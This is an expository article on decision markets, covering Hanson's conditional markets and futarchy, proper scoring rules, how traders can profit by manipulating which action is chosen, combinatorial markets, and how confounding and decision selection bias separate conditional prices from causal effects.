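# Decision Markets: Choosing Actions by Betting, and Whether the Resulting Agent Would Keep Its Own Decision Rule

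## From forecasting events to choosing actions

A decision market is a set of betting markets, one for each action a decision maker could take. Traders in each market bet on what would happen if the decision maker took that action, and the decision maker uses the prices as forecasts to choose an action. The economist Robin Hanson first posted the idea in 1996. Economists and computer scientists have since studied how such markets should pay their traders, and theorists of artificial agents have used the idea to describe an agent that decides by running an internal market.

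*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. For simplicity, the investment ends in a profit or a loss, and the company cares only about which. Outside experts know more about both technologies than the managers do, so the company needs to pay them in a way that lets them expect to earn the most by being honest.

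### Contracts and prices

Suppose first that the company has already decided to build a wind farm and only wants to know whether the farm will make money. It can open a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose payouts depend on a future event. The simplest contract pays $1 if the wind farm makes a profit and nothing if it makes a loss.

A $1 contract is worth 40 cents on average to a trader who puts the chance of a profit at 40%. If she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average gain, she will buy at any price below 40 cents and sell at any price above it. She stops trading at 40 cents, so that price reveals her probability. When there are many traders, each pushes the price towards their own estimate, and observers treat the price at which the market settles as the joint forecast. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, give the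 standard interpretation that a $1 contract trading at $0.30 amounts to a forecast of 30%.

Reading a price as a probability is an approximation. In *Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) consider it reasonable to assume risk neutrality when stakes are small, but they warn that price and probability can differ when the event is tied to how much traders value an extra dollar. For example, people may pay more than the average payout for a contract that pays out in a recession, because that is when they most need the money. The economist Charles Manski objected more broadly that little theory supported reading prices as probabilities. In response, *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* gives conditions under which the price equals the traders' average belief, and a wider class of models in which it usually stays close to that average.

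In practice, prices have forecast well enough to make the approximation worth using. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that over four US presidential elections, final-week prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets missed the parties' vote shares by an average of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for the last Gallup poll.

To forecast the size of its profit, the company can list what Wolfers and Zitzewitz call an index contract, which pays in proportion to some number rather than all or nothing. For example, it could pay $1 for every million dollars of profit. The contract's price then estimates the average profit that traders expect.

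### Paying a forecaster for accuracy

If the company has only one expert, she has nobody to trade against. The company can instead pay her using a scoring rule, a formula that calculates her payment from her forecast and the observed outcome.

The formula must be chosen carefully, because some formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose she is paid, in dollars, the probability she gave to the outcome that happened, and she believes that wind has a 40% chance of profit. If she reports 40%, she earns 40 cents with probability 0.4 and 60 cents with probability 0.6, an average of 52 cents. If she claims to be certain of a loss, she earns a dollar 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 60 cents.

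The quadratic scoring rule removes the temptation by charging for confidence:

score = 2 × (probability given to what happened) − (sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast)

Here is what the same expert, who still believes in a 40% chance of profit, would earn from four different reports.

| Reported chance of profit | Score if profit | Score if loss | Her expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
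| 0% | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 20% | −0.28 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

Reporting her true belief maximizes her expected score, whatever that belief is. If she believes the probability is q and reports r, her expected score is q² + (1 − q)² − 2(r − q)². Her report affects only the last term, a penalty that grows with the distance between r and q and is zero only when they are equal.

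A payment scheme is proper if reporting one's true belief earns at least as much, in expectation, as any other report. It is strictly proper if every other report earns less in expectation. Chen and colleagues point out that paying an expert a flat $5 is proper, since she gains nothing by lying, but it gives her no reason to take care.

The quadratic rule is one of a large family of strictly proper rules. Under it, an honest expert who believes an event has probability q has an expected score of q² + (1 − q)², which is a bowl-shaped curve when plotted against q. If she reports r, her expected score is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at r. The curve lies above every such line except at the point of contact, so she maximizes her expected score by reporting q. Any strictly convex function, meaning one whose curve is bowl-shaped with no straight stretches, yields a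 strictly proper rule in this way, and every strictly proper rule comes from such a function.

Hanson devised the market scoring rule to hire many experts without paying each of them for repeating the last. Anyone may change a public forecast, and whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. In the slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson describes this as a scoring rule that anyone can use at any time if they pay off the last user.

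Suppose the forecast that the wind farm will make a profit starts at 50%, which the quadratic rule scores at 0.50 either way. Ana moves it to 40%. If the wind farm loses money, she gains 0.68 − 0.50, or 18 cents, and if it makes a profit, she owes 22 cents. Ben then moves the forecast from 40% to 70%. He gains 54 cents if the wind farm makes a profit and owes 66 cents if it loses money. If each moved the forecast to what they believed, Ana expected to gain 2 cents and Ben 18. A trader can't change the old forecast's score, so subtracting it doesn't change which report is best for the trader, and a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper when used this way.

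The company's total payment also stays small. When the payments to all the traders are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the score of the final forecast minus the score of the first. In the wind example, this total can never exceed 50 cents, however many people take part (a real company would multiply every score by some large number). Software can run the same scheme by quoting prices and selling contracts, so traders need not see the arithmetic. Wang and Pfeiffer note two advantages of this approach: people already know how to trade, and what they pay up front covers anything they might owe.

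The guarantee covers only a single forecast, considered by itself. A trader who plans to come back might post a false forecast, let others follow it, and then profit from correcting them. Economists call a trader myopic if she considers only the payment for her present forecast, and the incentive results of Chen and colleagues are about myopic traders.

### Bets that depend on the action

Before the company chooses between solar and wind, it wants a forecast for each. An ordinary contract on "the company makes a profit" will not help much, because its price combines the chance of profit under each option with the chance that the company chooses that option.

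An analyst can sometimes separate such a blend into its parts. *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives an example. After a new scandal, the market probability that Graham Platner would drop out of Maine's Democratic primary jumped in a day from 9% to 96%, while the probability of a Democratic win rose from 54% to 63%. If the 87-point rise in the first probability caused the 9-point rise in the second, then a certain withdrawal would be worth about 9 ÷ 0.87, or 10.3 points, to the party. This estimate is valid only if the scandal affected the party's chances solely by making Platner's withdrawal more likely. It also became available only after the scandal, and the party could have used it better earlier.

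Traders can bet on the question directly with a conditional contract, which the market cancels, returning everyone's money, unless a stated condition comes true. In the energy case, one such contract pays $1 if wind makes a profit and refunds the buyer if the company does not build wind.

The refund makes the price conditional. Suppose a trader thinks wind would have a 40% chance of profit if built, and the contract costs 35 cents. Let w be the probability that the company builds wind. With probability w, her bet stands and she gains 5 cents on average; otherwise she gets her 35 cents back. Her expected gain is 5w cents, which is positive whenever w is above zero. She will therefore buy at any price up to 40 cents, and she doesn't need to predict what the company will do.

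Hanson described bets of this kind in his first post on the subject, while he was a graduate student at Caltech. His example in *Policy Markets* was the coming US election. One set of bets on war would be valid only if Bill Clinton won, and another only if he lost. Voters could then compare the two prices to see whether traders thought war more likely under Clinton.

He also showed how to get the same prices without refunding anybody. Suppose a bank issues one asset that pays $1 if the energy company builds wind, and a second that pays $1 if the company builds wind and makes a profit. People then trade the second asset for fractions of the first. If traders think there is a 50% chance that the company builds wind and a 20% chance that it builds wind and makes a profit, the second asset will trade for 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%, of the first. This is the probability that the company makes a profit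 given that it builds wind.

### Hanson's design

In *My Best Idea* (2026), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson called decision markets a simple combination of two old ideas: speculative markets are good at gathering scattered information, and information is valuable mainly when it bears on a particular decision. A market is therefore most useful when it estimates what would happen under each option in a decision someone actually faces.

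In a 1999 journal article and in talks that year, Hanson set out the version that later theorists took as their starting point. For the energy company, it works as follows.

1. The company opens one conditional market for each action: profit given solar, and profit given wind.
2. Traders bet in both until the markets close. Say that solar ends at 67 cents and wind at 40.
3. The company compares the prices and builds solar.
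4. It cancels the wind market and refunds everyone in it. Solar contracts pay $1 or nothing once the company knows whether solar made a profit.

Step 3 needs a decision rule, a function that turns the final forecasts into an action or a probability for each action. The company here follows the max rule and takes the action with the best forecast. Some other rules involve a lottery.

The same design can be applied outside energy. *Decision Markets* (Hanson, 1999), a set of slides for a talk that October, pairs possible choices with measures of success, such as school vouchers with test scores and the choice of a chief executive with the company's share price. Its worked example is gun control, with one price for less crime given gun control and another for less crime without it. At the time, Hanson meant the prices as advice, which he hoped the public would come to respect and politicians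 would find hard to ignore. Later, in *Futarchy Details* on Overcoming Bias, he preferred to have market prices determine the decision at a time announced in advance.

The best-known application is to government. In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposed a system of the same name in which citizens would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps starting from gross domestic product and adding factors such as health, leisure and the environment, and officials would calculate it after the fact. For each proposed policy, traders would bet on that measure in two conditional markets, one where bets stand only if the policy passes and one where they stand only if it fails. If the price in the first market was clearly higher, the policy would become law. Hanson argues that many nations adopt policies that well-informed people could have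 told them were bad, and that a market gives such people a reason to speak up and the ignorant a reason to stay out. He intends the scheme to favour no ideology, since it could lead to a very large state or a very small one depending on what voters asked for. No country has tried it, and trials of decision markets in smaller organisations began only in the last few years.

### Two differences from a prediction market

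On paper a decision market looks like several prediction markets side by side. Chen and colleagues arrange the forecasts in a grid with one row for each action:

| | Profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 3/5 |

A prediction market would have a single row, and traders would eventually learn its outcome. Using several rows to make a decision changes the situation in two ways.

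The first change is that forecasts help determine which future is observed. A bet on Friday's rain doesn't affect the rain, but a trader who lowers the market's forecast for wind power may cause the company to build solar instead, so that only the solar bets pay out. Traders can therefore sometimes gain by misreporting, even under a scoring rule that is strictly proper in an ordinary prediction market.

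The second is that nobody checks the forecasts for the actions not taken. Once the company has built solar, traders in the wind market get their money back whether or not 2/5 was a good forecast. Because the trader's expected gain is 5w cents, the reward for knowing anything about wind falls towards zero as the chance of building it does. A company with twenty options would learn the outcome of only one and cancel the other nineteen markets.

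### Newcomb's problem and two ways to choose

The question "what would happen if the company built wind" has two readings. The standard way to distinguish them is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. The day before, a predictor with a long record of being right about such players, say 99% of the time, forecast her choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. The predictor has left, and nothing she does can change the contents.

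Evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action with the best expected outcome, weighing each outcome by its probability given that the agent takes that action. Given that she takes one box, the million is there with probability 99%, so her average payoff is $990,000. Given that she takes both, that probability is 1%, and her average payoff is $11,000, including the extra thousand. EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

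Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the action one expects to cause the best outcome. It weighs each outcome by how likely the action is to cause it, and treats anything the action cannot influence as fixed. Her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. Whether that box is full or empty, taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 richer than taking only the opaque one, so CDT recommends taking both. Philosophers still disagree about whether she should take one box or both.

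The two theories agree whenever an action carries no news about the world beyond its own effects, as in many ordinary choices, but they disagree when the choice is also a symptom of something else. This disagreement matters for decision markets because a conditional price estimates the probability of an outcome given an action, which is the quantity EDT uses. Suppose spectators could bet on whether Newcomb's player will leave with at least a million dollars. Bets that stand only if she takes one box would trade near 99 cents, and bets that stand only if she takes both would trade near 1 cent, so under the max rule she would take one. Hanson lists Newcomb's problem as a relative of what he calls decision selection bias, the gap between price and causal effect that can arise when taking an action reveals something about the world.

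An agent is reflectively consistent if, judging by its own standards, it would not choose to replace its decision rule with another. For example, suppose a committee decides everything by majority vote. If a majority would vote to hand all future decisions to the chair, the committee is not reflectively consistent.

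## Why forecasters gain by misreporting when their forecasts choose the action

Hanson's design pays only for forecasts about the action taken, so it can reward a trader for misreporting a forecast, even under the quadratic scoring rule. Chen and colleagues use the example of the solar and wind company to show how.

### A profitable lie about wind

Market prices imply a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind, and the company follows the max rule. One last expert arrives before trading closes. She also puts wind at 2/5, but she knows something bad about solar.

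| | Market's chance of profit | Her belief | Her false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 |

If she tells the truth, wind ends with the better forecast and the company builds it. The company then voids the solar market, where she made her correction. She changed nothing in the wind market, so she earns nothing, even though her information moved the company from an option with a 1/3 chance of profit to one with a 2/5 chance.

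Now suppose she claims that wind has no chance. The company builds solar and voids the wind market, so her wind forecast is never scored. Her solar forecast scores 1/9 if solar makes a profit and 7/9 if it makes a loss, while the forecast she replaced scores 7/9 and 1/9. So she owes 2/3 of a dollar after a profit and collects 2/3 of a dollar after a loss. Because she thinks a loss is twice as likely, she expects to gain 2/3 × 2/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 of a dollar, or about 22 cents.

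She would have earned the same amount with any figure for wind below 1/3. The company builds solar because she knows that solar is worse than the market price implies.

Good news about an action can also lead a forecaster to misreport. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she says so, the manager still hires B and she earns nothing. If she pretends that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A, who is ten percentage points less likely to finish on time, and the expert is paid for raising A's forecast from 60% to 70%.

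The two experts care which action the decision maker takes only as far as it affects what the market pays them. Traders who also own shares in a solar company raise a separate problem.

### Forecasts that go untested

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave the first formal analysis of these incentives in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They began with a single expert, who reports a chance of success for every action and whose report alone determines the choice. They also assumed a deterministic decision rule, under which the same forecasts always lead to the same action.

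Their first result is that no deterministic rule has a strictly proper payment scheme. Consider an expert who believes that solar has a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. If she reports 1/5 for wind instead, the company still builds solar, and her wind forecast doesn't affect solar's results. The company could pay her more for a lower wind forecast, but it could not reward her for an accurate one, because wind is never built. A second expert who agreed about solar but believed 1/5 for wind would expect the same payment as the first from any report that leads the company to build solar. No formula can therefore make both experts strictly better off reporting their own beliefs.

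The same argument works for any deterministic rule, because two sets of forecasts can always lead to the same action and differ only in what they predict for another action. Chen and colleagues extended the result, for markets, to every decision rule that lacks full support, meaning that it can leave some action with no chance of being chosen. This is why one later remedy makes the company choose partly at random.

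A company that builds solar may not mind a careless forecast for wind, as long as wind really was the worse option. Othman and Sandholm therefore proposed a weaker standard, which they called quasi-strict properness. Under the max rule, a payment scheme that meets this standard gives the expert a strict incentive to get the best action chosen and to report that action's chance of success accurately, though her other forecasts may be false.

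### Why symmetric scores can favour the worse action

Most familiar scoring rules fail even this weaker test. A scoring rule is symmetric if it pays the same for forecasting a 70% chance of success when the action succeeds as for forecasting a 30% chance when it fails. The quadratic and logarithmic rules are both symmetric. The logarithmic rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper under the max rule.

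In their example, an expert thinks one action, say building solar, has a 50% chance of success and the other, building wind, has a 25% chance. Suppose the company pays her one dollar plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If she tells the truth, the company builds solar and she earns 1 + log(0.5), or about $0.70, whether solar succeeds or fails.

If she instead claims that solar has only a 20% chance, the company builds wind. She has told the truth about wind, so she earns 1 + log(0.25) = 0.398 a quarter of the time and 1 + log(0.75) = 0.875 the rest of the time. Her average is 0.756, which is more than she would earn by reporting honestly on both.

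The expert gains by lying because a symmetric score is higher on average when the question is more predictable. An event with two outcomes is hardest to predict when both are equally likely, so an action that usually fails is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance of success. Under the quadratic rule, for example, an honest expert expects a score of 0.50 if solar is chosen and 0.625 if wind is chosen.

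The general proof uses the same bowl-shaped curve. To get an accurate forecast for the action taken, the company needs the expert's expected payment for an honest forecast to be a strictly convex function of the chance of success. To get the best action chosen, it also needs that payment to rise with the chance of success over the whole range from 0% to 100%. A symmetric rule pays the same at 25% as at 75%, so its curve falls until 50% and then rises. If two actions both have a chance of success below 50%, the expert therefore prefers the worse one.

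*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) restates this result and shows that a decision maker can avoid it by making two or more forecasters compete. Othman and Sandholm kept the single expert and changed how the expert is paid.

### An asymmetric rule for one expert

Their rule looks only at p, the chance of success that the expert reported for the action the company takes. It pays her:

- after a success, f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)²
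- after a failure, g(p) = −p²

Suppose she believes the chance is q. Her expected payment is q × f(p) + (1 − q) × g(p), which simplifies to q² − (p − q)². The second term is a penalty for misreporting. The first is what she expects to earn by telling the truth, and it rises with q, so she expects to earn the most when the company takes the action she thinks is most likely to succeed.

Here are the expected payments for the expert who believes in 50% for solar and 25% for wind.

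| Report (solar, wind) | Company builds | Logarithmic rule | Asymmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% (true) | Solar | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 20%, 25% | Wind | 0.756 | 0.06 |
| 50%, 60% | Wind | 0.65 | −0.06 |

The asymmetric rule is a close relative of the quadratic one. Halve the quadratic score, add 50 cents if the action succeeds and subtract 50 cents if it fails, and the result is exactly f and g. The half-dollar stake gives the expert an interest in success. It doesn't distort her forecast, because once the company has picked an action, she wins or loses the stake regardless of the number she reported. (A company can drop the forecast altogether and pay her only a share of the profit, which is a different scheme with its own limits.)

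Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, derived such rules from strictly convex curves, one for each action, where an ordinary forecast needs only one. The company takes the action whose curve is highest at the chance reported for that action. If every action has the curve p², the company follows the max rule and the payments are f and g.

Other curves suit other decision rules. For instance, (p − 0.5)² suits a company that wants the action whose chance of success is farthest from 50%. Symmetric scores are therefore useful to a decision maker who wants predictability more than success.

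The construction also handles numerical outcomes, such as profit. Suppose the expert reports an expected profit of U for the chosen action and the actual profit is u. Chen and Kash would pay her 2Uu − U². If the true expected profit is m, her expected payment is m² − (U − m)², which is highest, at m², when she reports honestly. This works only if expected profits cannot be negative. Otherwise she would expect to earn 100 from an action with an expected loss of 10, but only 25 from one with an expected profit of 5.

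Chen and Kash also had to repair the definition of quasi-strict properness. Suppose an expert thinks solar and wind both have a 50% chance, but reports 40% for solar. The company builds wind and pays her 0.25 on average, the same as for the truth. Because this lie earns as much as the truth, Othman and Sandholm's own rule failed the original definition, although the lie didn't harm the company. Under the repaired definition, truth must earn at least as much as any other report, and strictly more than any report that misstates the expert's belief about an action the company might take in response to that report. This definition alone doesn't guarantee that the company takes the best action, but Chen and Kash proved that the rules they construct do.

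### Why the cure fails in a market

The company could try to turn the asymmetric rule into a market by paying each trader the new score minus the old one. The half-dollar stake appears in both scores, so it cancels and leaves half of the quadratic rule. The expert who lied about wind in the first example can then profit from the same lie, but gains 1/9 of a dollar instead of 2/9.

Chen and Kash describe a trader who changes a forecast as buying the new forecast's score and paying the old one's. She cannot affect the old score in a prediction market, but in a decision market her report helps determine which action's old score the company subtracts. She will want the company to choose an action whose old forecast she knows to be badly wrong, because that forecast is likely to score poorly.

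Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for the max rule avoids this. Their example has two actions, and a trader who believes that the first has an 80% chance of success and the second 75%. The market already has the first right but gives the second only 30%. If she corrects the second forecast to 75%, the company takes the first action and she earns nothing. If she exaggerates and reports 81%, the company takes the second action. Her forecast is now off by 6 points where the old one was off by 45, so under the asymmetric rule she expects to gain 0.45² − 0.06², or about 0.20. (Chen and Kash print 0.15 for this example, but the scores they list give 0.199.)

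She takes little risk by exaggerating. If the company takes the second action, she expects a profit, and if later traders push the company back to the first action, the company voids her bet. Later traders who share her beliefs gain nothing by correcting her exaggeration, because the company would then take the first action, whose forecast was already right. Chen and Kash conclude that the market may get stuck at forecasts of 80% and 81%.

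The proof for other scoring rules relies only on the fact that a small error in a report reduces the trader's expected payment only slightly. Suppose the market badly underrates the second action. Under any rule that rewards accuracy, a trader who reports the truth about that action expects to gain if the company takes it, and she still expects to gain if her report is slightly too high. Now suppose the first action is better than the second, but by less than she exaggerates. If she reports honestly, the company chooses the first action and she earns nothing, so she does better to exaggerate and get the second action chosen.

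Brown and McCormick (2026, *Carroll Mechanisms*) interpret the theorem as a warning that it is hard in general to make real decisions with anything like a prediction market, because even a neutral, fully informed trader may profit from a bad choice.

The theorem assumes that the company follows the max rule, that the trader trades last or acts as though she does, and that the company pays her the difference between two scores. Chen and Kash examine what happens when some of these assumptions fail.

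If a trader is confident that the final forecasts will be right whatever she reports, she regards the company's choice as fixed, and an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule gives her no reason to lie. She still earns nothing for information about actions she expects the company to reject. Her confidence is also hardest to maintain near the close, when nobody may be left to correct a false forecast.

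Traders may also disagree. A trader whose own estimates for the two actions are 79% and 74% will think the stuck forecasts of 80% and 81% are both wrong, and will have a reason to change at least one of them. This gets the market unstuck, but her new forecasts may still not be honest.

The company could also pay a trader for her own forecast alone, using the asymmetric rule without subtracting the old score. She would then be in the same position as the single expert and do best by telling the truth. However, the company's cost grows with the number of traders who receive this offer. When the best action has an 80% chance of success, each honest forecast costs the company 0.64 on average, whereas the shared scheme never costs more than 1 in total. Chen and Kash suggest making the offer to one randomly chosen trader every hour or every day.

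### How much a better scoring rule can help

In response to their theorem, Othman and Sandholm designed automated market makers (programs that quote prices and take the other side of every trade) to minimize the gain from manipulation. Chen and Kash note that these designs reduce the incentive to manipulate but don't eliminate it.

The shape of the curve limits how well any such design can discourage exaggeration. Under the curve p², raising a forecast from 20% to a true 30% pays as much as raising one from 80% to a true 90%. A steeper curve makes errors at the high end cost more, including those created by exaggeration. With the curve e^(10p), for example, a trader never gains by exaggerating the chance of success of an action that is ten or more percentage points worse than the best one. Under p² she sometimes does. Suppose the best action has an 80% chance of success, and the market gives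 30% to another action whose true chance is 60%. She expects to gain 0.3² − 0.2² = 0.05 by raising the second action's forecast just past 80%.

The steep curve pays about 400 times as much for correcting a forecast from 80% to 90% as for correcting one from 20% to 30%, so traders have little reason to study options that look weak. It also doesn't prevent the original lie in the energy example, where the expert told the truth about solar and disparaged wind. Under any scoring rule, the last trader can disparage an action without losing money, because the company voids the market in which she lied.

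Understating an option's chances is riskier when others can still trade. If someone restored the wind forecast to 2/5 and the company built wind, the expert who had called it hopeless would owe 32 cents on average under the quadratic rule. She could reduce that risk by forecasting just below 1/3 instead.

### Putting every outcome in one market

All of these manipulations exploit voided bets, so an obvious response is to stop voiding them. Othman and Sandholm considered a design that puts every combination of action and outcome into a single probability space. For the energy company, there would be four kinds of share, and exactly one would pay $1. Suppose that they trade at these prices:

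| | Profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 60¢ | 30¢ |
| Wind | 4¢ | 6¢ |

Dividing the prices gives the conditional forecasts, as with Hanson's refund-free assets. The chance of profit is 60 ÷ 90, or 2/3, given solar and 4 ÷ 10, or 2/5, given wind. The prices also include a forecast of the decision itself, a 90% chance that the company builds solar.

Brown and McCormick describe how an automated market maker can run such a market with the logarithmic market scoring rule. The market maker tracks the number of shares q sold for each outcome and sets that outcome's price at e^(q/b) divided by the sum of e^(q/b) over all outcomes. The number b controls how much money it takes to move the prices. If a trader moves an outcome's price from p to r and that outcome happens, the trader gains b × ln(r ÷ p).

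Othman and Sandholm proved that the single probability space also gives traders poor incentives. One reason is that the last trader can profit by influencing which action is chosen. Suppose that b is $100 and that she knows nothing about energy. She buys both kinds of wind share in proportions that keep wind's conditional forecast at 40%, until together they cost 99 cents. She then spends a little more to push solar's conditional forecast below 40%, and the company builds wind. Both wind shares have risen to 9.9 times their old price, so she gains 100 × ln(9.9), or about $229, whether or not wind makes a profit.

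If she had left the forecasts alone and bet on solar, she could have raised its combined price only from 90 to 99 cents, gaining about $10. The bets on wind were cheap because everyone expected the company to reject it. In Hanson's separate conditional markets, by contrast, a trader with no information could not expect to profit from changing the decision.

Bailey (2025), in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, a post on the betting site Manifold, later proposed the same four linked shares for a different reason, to avoid refunds. Suppose a trader spends €50 on 100 conditional contracts for option A at 50 cents each, and sells them for €75 when the price rises. If the decision maker then takes option B, refunding the trades means the site has to recover her €25 profit, which she may already have withdrawn. To prevent that, the site must lock up her winnings until the decision.

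She can build the same bet from four linked shares. She buys 50 shares of each of the two outcomes under B, which guarantees her €50 back if the decision maker takes B, and spends the rest of her €50 on shares that pay if A goes well. When the price rises, she buys offsetting shares for another €25. A complete set of four shares is always worth €1, so she can cash in 75 sets and recover the €75 she has spent. She still holds shares that pay €25 if the decision maker takes A, and she can sell them at once.

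A market of this kind also helps someone who knows only that A is better than B by more than the prices imply. She can bet on success under A and on failure under B, making each bet larger the less likely that option is to be taken. Bailey points out that she can work out the proportions from the market's prices for the decision. If those prices are right, her expected gain depends only on how far the true gap between the options exceeds the forecast gap.

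A commenter on the post argues that the design resists manipulation better than ordinary futarchy because manipulators cannot count on refunds. That holds for a manipulator who fails to change the decision, but one who succeeds also wins her bet on it, like the last trader in the wind shares. The commenter had seen only chaotic manipulation and was unsure whether the design would also resist more strategic attempts better. Averaging the prices over a period, which Bailey allows, would weaken the last trader's control, though anyone rich enough to move the average could still bet on the decision she was causing.

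Brown and McCormick, who built a system on a combinatorial market in late 2025, concede that it does not yet make decisions in a principled way.

### Betting only on success

In Othman and Sandholm's other alternative, traders bet on the outcome unconditionally. The energy company would list one contract that pays $1 if it makes a profit, whatever it builds, and would never void a bet. Othman and Sandholm found that this design can stop people from trading at all.

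Suppose the company plans to build solar, traders give solar and wind each a 60% chance of success, and the contract trades at 60 cents. One trader learns that solar's true chance is 30%. In an ordinary prediction market, she would sell at 60 cents and expect to make up to 30 cents on each contract. In this market, if the company takes her selling as a warning and switches to wind, the contract is worth 60 cents again, and she loses money on every contract she sold for less. She can profit from her information only if the company ignores it. If she expects the company to listen, she stays out, and the company builds solar.

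## What a conditional price measures: an action's effect or the news it carries

Conditional prices can mislead a decision maker even if every trader is honest and nobody tries to steer the decision. They forecast what will happen if she takes an action, and her taking it may reveal something about the world that the action did not cause.

Two expressions from statistics distinguish these. Let W be the outcome she cares about, such as profit or national welfare. E[W | A] is the average of W over the situations in which she takes action A. E[W | do(A)] is the average of W if someone imposed A in every situation, whatever she would otherwise have done. Under CDT, she should compare actions by E[W | do(A)].

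A conditional contract tracks the first. Suppose the contract costs x, pays W if she takes A, and refunds x if she doesn't. A buyer's expected gain is

P(A) × (E[W | A] − x)

which is positive whenever the price is below E[W | A]. The buyer makes or loses money only in situations where the decision maker takes A, so the buyer has to ask what those situations are like.

A trader who accepts CDT reaches the same answer. She is choosing whether to buy the contract, and if her trade is too small to affect the decision, buying causes her to gain the amount above on average. She may be certain that A does harm and still pay a high price for the contract, because people tend to take A when things are going well.

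### An election that changes nothing

In an example from *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), American voters are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush and want to know whether the choice affects the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack. Meanwhile, a rebellion may overthrow Kim Jong-un. The example has seven equally likely states of the world, few enough to count by hand.

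| State | Does Kim stay in power? | Election winner | Nuclear attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Clinton | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Clinton | No |
| 3 | Yes | Bush | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Bush | No |
| 5 | No | Clinton | No |
| 6 | No | Bush | No |
| 7 | No | Bush | No |

The example assumes that in each state, the other candidate's victory would not have changed whether an attack occurred. The chance of an attack would therefore be 2/7 if either candidate were made the winner in all seven states. But Clinton wins in three states and Bush in four, and one state in each group has an attack. Market prices would imply a risk of 1/3 given Clinton and 1/4 given Bush, and voters who followed them would elect Bush to reduce a risk that their choice doesn't affect.

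Kim's survival is a confounder, a common cause of the decision and the outcome. In this example traders bet on combinations such as "Clinton wins and there is an attack". That contract would trade at 1/7 of its payout, and dividing this fraction by the 3/7 chance that Clinton wins gives 1/3 again. So linked shares that avoid refunds have the same problem as cancelled bets.

Voters could correct for Kim by running separate markets for the case where he stays and the case where he falls. If he stays, the chance of an attack is 1/2 under either candidate, and if he falls it is zero. Weighting these by the 4/7 chance that he stays gives 2/7 for both candidates. But this requires a market for every combination of confounders. With ten yes-or-no confounders, each candidate would need 1,024 markets, and the exchange would cancel the bets in nearly all of them. Traders might also disagree about which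 confounders mattered.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that for a conditional price to measure an action's effect, the outcome must not influence the action, and nothing else may influence both. Dynomight later gave the example of bets on nuclear war given a no-fly zone over Ukraine, which fail the second condition. A no-fly zone could lead to war by bringing American and Russian forces into direct combat, but a leader who declared one might also be willing to take other risks, and traders would price that in too.

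In between, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld had argued in 2017 that futarchy implements EDT, with Newcomb's problem as his example.

### Price, then information, then decision

Hanson had recognised the problem from the start and called it decision selection bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a company is deciding whether to fire its chief executive. Hanson's figure uses an oval of equally likely share values, but two possibilities are enough to show the problem.

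Suppose a company's shares would be worth $60 if it fired its chief executive. If it kept him, they would be equally likely to be worth $90 or $20, an average of $55. Traders don't know which, but the board does, and it will keep him only if the shares would be worth $90. Contracts that take effect only if he stays therefore trade at $90, and contracts that take effect only if he goes trade at $60. Given what traders know, firing him is $5 better on average, but the prices make keeping him look $30 better.

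These prices don't harm a board that ignores them and uses what it knows. But they mislead a shareholder who reads them as advice, and they would mislead the board if it decided by them alone.

Hanson chose his oval as a worst case. He also plots ovals with many other correlations between the two share values and concludes that the problem is rare overall. The plots support this for decisions of that form, but they cannot show how often real decision makers know something important that traders don't.

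Hanson's main reply is that the bias arises only if traders set prices, new information then arrives, and someone uses that information to decide. He proposes several ways to prevent this sequence.

- Let the prices determine the decision directly, so that nobody adds information afterwards.
- If people make the decision, publish what they know or let them and their insiders trade, so that the prices include it.
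- Announce when the decision will happen. Traders then need not fear that someone will decide later, knowing more.
- Measure the prices over a short period fixed in advance, and pay more for information just before it begins, so that people don't hold news back until the measurement.

To see why this would work, suppose the prices already reflect all the information that will influence the decision. A trader who knows the prices then learns nothing more from the decision. To that trader, the situations where the decision maker takes A don't differ systematically from the others, so E[W | A] equals E[W | do(A)] in any ordinary case.

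Some of Hanson's critics have accepted a version of this. Anders_H thought the procedure would work in theory if the voters bound themselves to follow the market and cancelled the bets on the losing candidate. In the comments on that post, a reader pointed out that if everyone learned Kim's fate before the election, the prices would by then be equal for both candidates. Anders_H replied, describing the same sequence as Hanson, that the bias affects someone who trades before the arrival of news that will influence both the decision and the outcome.

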